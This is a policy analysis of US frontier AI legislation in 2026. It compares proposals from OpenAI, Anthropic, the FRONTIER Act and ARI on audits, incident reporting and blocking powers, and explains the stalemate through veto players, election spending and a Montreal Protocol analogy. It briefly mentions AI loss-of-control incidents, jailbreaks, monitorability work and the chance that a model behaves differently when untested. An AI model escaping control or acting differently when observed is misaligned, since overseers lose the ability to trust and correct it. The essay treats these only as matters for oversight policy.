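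Members of Congress are working on AI, despite its low scores. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the July version of the bill had at least three Republican sponsors and two Democratic ones. Congress's score of 1 on whistleblowers comes from a separate Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with support from both parties. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the FRONTIER Act for giving employees no way to report a violation.

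### How far agreement reaches

Agreement on a measure is only as high as the lowest score among the parties that can block it, and those parties depend on how the measure would be adopted. A federal law needs approval from Congress and normally the president. A state law needs approval from that state's legislature and governor, although Congress can displace it later. A joint pledge needs the agreement of every company expected to sign. Developers and voters can pressure legislators but can't veto a law, and China's score matters only for measures that need its cooperation, such as a long slowdown.

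Incident reporting scores 3 as a state law in California, New York and Illinois, but only 1 as a federal law, because Congress and the executive both score 1. The executive's score is a judgement. The president's task force told developers to report incidents, which is more than a speech, but nobody signed anything and the instruction carries no penalty. Raising the executive's score to 2 would not change the federal score while Congress stays at 1.

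The federal bills differ on reporting deadlines and on what counts as an incident. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) allows seven days to report. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) allows 72 hours and counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. Unlike California, it doesn't require that someone be hurt. The break-ins of July 2026 would probably have qualified under this bill, but it doesn't define loss of control, so a company could dispute this.

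For independent evaluation, the answer is 1 as a federal law, 2 as a pledge and 3 in Illinois. OpenAI's position has moved furthest on this measure. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, its head of global affairs endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement on September 15, though he supported only parts of the bill. This was the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind.

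These scores somewhat overstate what the parties have accepted, because "evaluation" covers both audits of a company and tests of its models. Illinois and the White House accord require audits. If the row covered only pre-release model tests, the states' score would fall from 3 to 0, and most of what remained in the United States would be voluntary. Anthropic says it already submits its systems to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, as it was free to do.

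The executive's score of 1 for blocking authority is the most disputable in the table. The Trump administration stopped two Anthropic models on June 12 and lifted the order on June 30, a reversal that Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls part of a volatile approach. The Journal reports that the administration also had OpenAI temporarily limit GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. These actions alone could justify a 3, but the score would be 0 if it measured only whether the president would sign a law creating such a power. The 1 is a compromise, and it means that agreement on a federal blocking law reaches stated support at most.

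Among developers, Anthropic supports a legal blocking power and OpenAI has rejected one. Anthropic gets only a 1 because it has not committed to a particular version. Its June framework lists options, and it has offered to keep discussing the terms in its October draft. OpenAI's 0 doesn't lower the result because the company has no veto over Congress, but its rejection does make the law harder to pass.

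### Five details in dispute

Parties with the same score can still want very different laws. The table compares four detailed proposals on the points that cause the most disagreement. The last column covers *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August. The FRONTIER Act column describes the July text, and Trahan's November revision may differ.

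| Detail | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act (July) | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Developer hires the auditor; CAISI tests models | Developer, with random assignment and a common fund as options | Developer hires and pays; some evaluators need a license | Government does the work at first; later, fees pass through a government fund |
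| Who sets the standard | Developer | Developer, with a public review by the evaluator | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | Government |
| Who must prove its case | Nobody, since no one can block a model | The agency | The commerce secretary | The government in an emergency; otherwise mostly the developer |
| How close the danger must be | Does not arise | A significant risk is enough | "Present or impending" risk | Present or imminent severe harm, for emergency orders |
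| Whether internal use counts | In periodic assessments | In risk reports | In assessments, reports and emergency orders | Everywhere |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may pay its auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The auditor still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year. ARI proposes sending fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating evaluators, and capping the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would have to be set carefully because the market is so small. An evaluator that worked equally for five developers would get 20% of its revenue from each, so a 10% cap would force it to find half its revenue elsewhere.

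The two plans also differ on liability for careless evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners duplicate the evaluators' work, and remove it once public safety depends on the private evaluator. ARI's rule is better because an evaluator with little to lose from missing a danger has less reason to look hard for it.

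Under the FRONTIER Act, a model meets the safety standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion in benefits fails. ARI's standards would instead set a minimum level of safety that could rise from one review to the next but never fall. A minimum like this is easier to defend to the people who would bear the risk, many of whom would get little of the $50 billion.

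The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the model then stays on the market under a blocking law but off it under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act. ARI's blueprint combines the two approaches. The government must justify an emergency order in court, but in ordinary cases a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate halts further development or deployment until someone resolves it. The rule for ordinary cases could therefore restrict developers more than the emergency power does.

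The proposals also differ on timing. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, with a fast hearing for the developer. The June restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a clear legal procedure could have kept its models off the market for longer.

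The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this refers to when the risk exists, not when the harm will happen, so officials might be able to act before anyone plans an attack. A developer's lawyers would reply that this reading gives the word "imminent" almost no effect. Congress could clarify the definition in one sentence.

The parties are closest on companies' internal use of their models. California requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, and all four proposals give the government some information about unreleased models. The parties disagree about whether anyone should be able to test or stop such a model. OpenAI proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation only before public release, whereas ARI would apply the same duties to internal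 use as to other forms of deployment.

### A package built from the highest scores

Within the United States, four measures have reached 3 by at least one route. A federal package could consist of these:

1. Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and must follow it.
2. They report serious incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control inside the company that injures nobody.
3. Employees and contractors who report serious dangers have legal protection.
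4. An independent auditor checks each company every year, and CAISI tests the most capable models before release.

The leading companies have already accepted most of the package somewhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices align with California's law and Europe's code. Illinois and New York have enacted the 72-hour deadline. The compulsory CAISI test goes beyond state law, but OpenAI has proposed one, and Anthropic also wants outside testing.

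State laws would need a separate rule. ARI proposes that a company that meets a federal duty should be treated as meeting a state duty on the same conduct, if the federal duty is at least as protective. A 72-hour federal report would then satisfy California's 15-day rule, but a future state law with a 48-hour deadline would still apply. The FRONTIER Act's July text went much further by barring new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

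ARI has also published six minimum conditions for any federal law, which are milder than its own blueprint. The four-part package does not pass:

| ARI's condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers do not set safety standards alone | Fails, because companies write their own frameworks |
| Standards are mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government | Half met: the duties are enforceable, but the government sets no level of safety |
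| Models pass a substantive, public evaluation and have adequate safeguards | Half met: testing is compulsory, but a model that fails can still go on sale |
| A fair, defined procedure exists for restricting a dangerous model | Fails |
| Independent checks, by government at first, confirm compliance | Mostly met, though private auditors start at once |
| Pre-emption is narrow and depends on a strong federal law | Fails if state duties give way, because the other conditions are not met |

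Two additions would fix most of these problems. The Commerce Department would set minimum safety standards that every framework has to meet, and a developer could not release a model that fell short of them until it fixed the model. The commerce secretary would also get an emergency power to stop a model, subject to quick court review. The narrow rule on state laws would then be acceptable too, because it would accompany a strong federal law.

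The additions also reduce agreement. The four original measures have already become law somewhere in the country, while federal standards and a blocking power have, at most, stated support. The package that most parties have accepted is therefore too weak for ARI, and the president and OpenAI have not yet accepted the one that would satisfy it. If Congress can pass only the four measures, it should not override any state law, which would meet ARI's condition on pre-emption without any loss to the public.

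### What each party would give up

OpenAI would have to give up the developer's final say over release and its goal of full pre-emption of state frontier laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's blueprint specifies pre-emption far more fully than measurement methods or thresholds. Anthropic would have to accept a deadline of 72 hours for incident reports instead of 15 days, and a rule that evaluators cannot simply vouch for their own qualifications. Meta would have to accept a legal obligation to do what it has so far only pledged to do.

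President Trump would have to sign a binding law on frontier models, which he has opposed. He might also lose some of the freedom he now has to act without such a law. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Had the Act been in force in June, Commerce would have had to show such a risk, and a narrow jailbreak might not have met that test. Export controls would presumably remain available for other purposes, so the courts would have to decide how much power the clause takes away.

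In Congress, Republicans who want a single national rule would get less pre-emption than the June draft offered. Democrats would have to put aside the MONITOR Act's licensing and the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth. States could still pass stricter laws but could no longer enforce their own version of a duty that an equally strict federal rule covers.

Voters would get the published test results, outside review and blocking power that large majorities support. Most also want slower development, but that would happen only where a company needs more time to make a particular model safe.

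## Why the parties have not settled on a common set of measures

Some parties have already made larger concessions than a common set of measures would require. OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024 and asked California for a stricter law two years later. President Trump revoked Biden's testing requirements in 2025 and set up his own testing scheme in 2026. At least six explanations for the lack of agreement are plausible, and each fits some measures much better than others.

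### Disagreement about the size and timing of the risk

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, while Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. If these differences were the main obstacle, people who disagree about the danger would rarely support the same measure.

People who disagree about AI risk often still agree on measures. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. A researcher who fears extinction, a banker who fears hackers and an attorney general concerned about consumer fraud can all support incident reports within 72 hours. The Illinois House passed its frontier AI law unanimously, though its members almost certainly did not all have the same view of AI risk.

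People who disagree about the chance of an AI disaster can agree more easily on a measure if it is cheap. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and removes one hundredth of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.01%. A long pause that costs $500 billion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% will both want the reporting rule, but only the second will want the pause.

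Support for a measure also depends on when people expect dangerous systems to arrive. A senator who expects them in 2035 can accept a law that takes effect in late 2028, but the same law looks almost useless to someone who expects them in 2027.

Disagreement about risk explains fairly well why pacing and prohibition have little support, but it doesn't explain why Congress has failed to require incident reports. Nor does it explain why Anthropic supports a legal blocking power and OpenAI rejects one, since the heads of both companies say the danger is serious enough to slow development.

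People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions. Most voters, and sometimes even Trump, can endorse "guardrails", which is also an abstraction. Courts can work out over decades what free speech means, but no American court or agency has the job of deciding what counts as an adequate guardrail. A law that imposed a general safety duty and had a regulator fill in the details would assign that job.

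### How many parties can say no

A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of these players grows or as their views move apart. The veto players for an ordinary US federal law are the House, the Senate and the president.

A simple model, like those in *Veto Games* (2000), places every possible policy on a line and assumes that each player prefers policies closer to its own ideal. Suppose the strictness of federal AI law runs from 0 to 10 and current policy is at 2. A player whose ideal is 5 will accept anything from 2 to 8, because nothing in that range is further from 5 than current policy is. The numbers in the table are invented.

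| Player | Ideal | Range the player accepts | Range left for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 7 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| 60th senator | 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| President | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The range of possible deals shrinks from 8 points to 6 and then to 2. If the president prefers a policy at 2 or lower, as Trump's opposition to legislation suggests, Congress cannot enact a stricter law without overriding a veto. If the 67th senator prefers 3.5, and two thirds of the House would accept whatever this senator accepts, Congress could override a veto to enact a law as strict as 5. That is still much milder than the House majority wants.

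Adding another player doesn't always make agreement harder. In this example, a committee with an ideal of 6 would change nothing, because it would accept everything the 60th senator accepts. This helps explain why California, New York and Illinois could pass frontier AI laws even though each, like the federal government, has two chambers and a chief executive. In each state, Democrats held both chambers and the governorship, and their views were fairly similar. But sharing a party doesn't guarantee agreement, since Newsom vetoed a bill from his own party in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later, once the legislature had moved into the range he would accept.

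The White House accord could also be no stricter than its least willing signatory would tolerate, because any of the seven companies could have refused to sign. All seven signed within weeks because the accord required little of them.

The EU's AI Act had to pass the European Parliament and a council of 27 national governments, yet it is stricter than any American law. Part of the reason is that the council decides such laws by qualified majority, so no single government has a veto. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation for the most general models, but they eventually accepted binding duties.

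Agreement can also become possible when new models make the existing rules less adequate. A policy that used to be worth 2 might now be worth 0, and a president whose ideal is 2 would then accept anything from 0 to 4. Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, when President Trump, who dislikes regulation, set up a testing scheme because new models were very good at hacking. He did not accept a law, even after the July break-ins.

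International agreements are also difficult because leaders must bargain with each other and win approval at home, which Putnam (1988) calls a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. The deals that a country would approve are its "win-set", and a lasting agreement has to fall within the win-sets of both sides. According to *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*, approval can be a formal vote or something informal, such as public approval ratings. For example, if Americans would approve limits from 2 to 5 and China's leaders would approve limits from 4 to 8, only a deal between 4 and 5 could work. If another American group with a veto would accept nothing above 3.5, no deal would be possible.

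So far, the need for domestic approval doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Trump has shown little interest in limits, while members of both parties in Congress have proposed them. The channel and dialogue that the two governments agreed on don't need a Senate vote.

Putnam's idea fits the companies better. Their heads agreed within hours in September, but each also has to satisfy investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering in November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders about $15 billion. According to ABC News, OpenAI has put off its own offering while it continues its safety work, so for now it doesn't have to answer to public shareholders.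 But it may still lose its position if it slows down alone.

### Distrust of whoever would hold the power

Parties can support a rule in principle but oppose it because they distrust whoever would apply it. If distrust matters, measures that leave little to anyone's judgment should pass more easily than those that give officials or companies wide discretion. This is roughly what has happened in the United States, where three states have passed laws that set reporting deadlines and require published frameworks, but no bill to let officials stop a model has become law.

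Anthropic has the most obvious reason to fear arbitrary decisions by the executive branch, since the Trump administration has already blacklisted the company and restricted its models. This helps explain why Anthropic's October draft bill gave the final decision to a judge.

Safety advocates and much of the public worry more about companies that write their own rules. OpenAI gave them a new reason to worry in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

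Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement over safety.

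Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for outside evaluation because evaluators inside a company learn a lot from talking to its staff, who will say less if they think a misjudged message could get them fired.

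California's whistleblower law would probably not have settled the matter. Its special protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, and METR is none of these. Congress could solve the problem by giving evaluators a legal right to information and protecting employees who answer their questions.

OpenAI has also split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the third safety group the company has dissolved. A reorganization can move work elsewhere without ending it, so this is weaker evidence than a canceled test would be. But it shows how easily a company can change internal safeguards that no law requires, and the White House accord relies heavily on such safeguards.

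Anthropic faced a broader attack in November, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared the day before the company's share offering. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, and over 1,000 people signed it within a week.

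Some of the criticism is well founded, since Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause and its October draft bill was weaker than the framework it had published in June. But Anthropic had also supported SB 53, let evaluators into its offices and delayed training its next model. The claim that it is trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good" is about its motives, which are much harder to establish than its record. Some of the signatories also run or invest in competing AI businesses.

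The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

The statement is an example of what Sunstein describes, because its signatories agree on a verdict for different reasons. It says that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills, but an opponent of regulation can read that phrase as an accusation that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. The statement endorses no law, and the coalition would probably break up if it tried to endorse one, because people who distrust the same company can still disagree completely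 about who should control it.

Distrust is also not always an obstacle. Large majorities of voters doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, and large majorities support a federal power to block risky systems, so many people must want the government to have a power they doubt it would use well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a European code even though the European Commission can fine them and order a model's withdrawal. A law can address much of the distrust by letting companies appeal quickly to a court and, for the public, by using evaluators the companies don't choose. Distrust is therefore a better explanation for many of the disputes over how to write a law than for the lack of one.

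### No agreed test of safety

No test can yet show that a frontier model is safe enough to release. This ought to make parties more willing to accept duties that an official can easily check, such as publishing a document, than duties that require someone to judge the model. The state laws follow this pattern, and even the Illinois audit requirement sets no level of safety that a company's models must meet.

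The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a model to help with making a pathogen, and fail every time. Under a standard rule, the upper limit on the true success rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 0.1% in this case. If people made a million similar attempts after the model's release, as many as 1,000 could therefore succeed. The testers would need three million attempts, all failures, to bring the limit down to one in a million. Even then, they would have to assume that real attackers are no more skilled than they are and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

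Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested to the Associated Press that the AI industry could judge success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. The goal is sensible, but aviation regulators have decades of data on flights and failed parts, and aircraft of the same type are much alike. Frontier developers have only a few years of experience, and each new model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

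Still, governments often act without a precise test. Courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without an agreed test of what made them too dangerous. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection don't depend on testing models. The lack of a good test makes a licensing or blocking law hard to write, but it can't explain why Congress has passed none of the simpler measures.

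### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors paid for much of the campaign spending on AI through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

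Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of the biggest donors. Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million. The company itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives the main totals:

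| Spending | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million | Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost |
| Leading the Future, against Alex Bores in a New York primary | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Groups linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham in South Carolina | $4.8 million | Graham lost |

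Using federal election records, Sledge calculated a slightly lower figure for the Bores race, $21.3 million from both networks, which was 42% of their spending on primaries.

If election money prevented agreement, politicians should lose elections for supporting AI rules. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act and lost, but his defeat is less of a warning to other politicians than it seems. The network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Even if the industry's advertisements decided the race, they defeated one critic without electing an opponent of regulation.

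Leading the Future did worse in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, where money can earn a politician's gratitude but is unlikely to change the result. Graham, the candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centers helped shape key races, but that opposition has little to do with catastrophic risk.

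A super PAC's overall record of wins is a poor measure of its influence. The cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*). It could claim a success rate of over 90% even though about half its money went to candidates who lost.

Some effects of the money don't appear in election results. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, the filings won't record it, and White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress has come from that kind of fear. Ordinary lobbying may also be more effective than advertising. Industry groups helped weaken SB 53 in 2025 without having to defeat anyone in an election.

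Money has probably weakened laws more than it has prevented them. Three states passed frontier AI laws although the industry opposed them or asked for weaker terms, and the bills introduced in Congress were stricter after the election than before it. AI money also supported both sides, so it does not explain well why they can't agree.

### Proposals age faster than legislatures act

A law can become outdated within a year of taking effect. SB 53's definition of a loss of control, for example, did not cover the July break-ins. Proposals also change quickly. A senator who accepted the terms of Anthropic's October draft would have agreed to less than the company was offering six weeks later.

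Both sides have a reason to wait. Safety advocates can expect a friendlier Congress in January 2027, and further incidents could strengthen their case. Opponents of regulation may hope the alarm will fade, or that American companies will need more freedom if China catches up. If each side thinks time will help it, neither will make its best offer now.

The proposed measures have changed much less than their details. The measures in most of the bills now before Congress were already in SB 1047 in 2024. The details that become outdated are thresholds and definitions, which legislators can let a regulator revise.

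Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, leaving members little time to study it. An AI disaster could lead to a law just as fast, and that law would probably be badly written unless a good text already existed. This is a reason to finish negotiating the bills now, even if Trump would veto them.

### What the Montreal Protocol suggests

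The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful international agreement on a technological danger. It limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Governments agreed to phase out CFCs in stages. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned about the chemicals in 1974, and the industry disputed the danger for years. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna, promising research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

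Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone losses. Countries with different views of the danger were able to accept a modest first step, and they tightened the rules as the evidence improved.

The protocol also made later steps easier by letting its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. In Tsebelis's terms, countries gave up part of their veto in advance. Congress could do something similar by agreeing once on a general safety duty and letting a regulator raise the required standard, so that later changes would not need the approval of 60 senators and the president.

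DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also changed its position, supporting international limits from 1986 after years of resistance. It had reason to expect American regulation anyway, and worldwide limits would bind its foreign competitors too and create a market for substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar reason to prefer one national standard to a growing number of state laws.

Amodei's plan for international agreements also proceeds in steps. ABC News reports that he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

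The comparison with ozone works well for the testing step but badly for the speed limit. Chemical companies could replace CFCs with another product that kept food just as cold, but AI companies have no such substitute, because customers pay for the capabilities a limit would hold back. Governments could also count CFCs in tons and measure the ozone layer directly, whereas there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

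Strategic rivalry is the biggest difference between AI and CFCs. A country that gave up CFCs did not give its rivals a military advantage, and American officials estimated that the cuts would benefit Americans far more than they cost, even if other countries did less. Pre-release testing of AI has some of these advantages, but a limit on the speed of AI development does not.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules would also be hard to copy for AI. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, which made it costly to stay out. Customs checks that can stop a shipment of refrigerant can't prevent people from downloading an open-weight model. Governments could still forbid cloud companies to host models that have not passed a test, which would affect many business users but not people who run models on their own hardware.

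The first binding international cuts to CFCs came thirteen years after the first warning about them. The cuts still worked because ozone loss was gradual. If Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents is even roughly right, governments will have to take the first steps much faster than they did in the 1980s.
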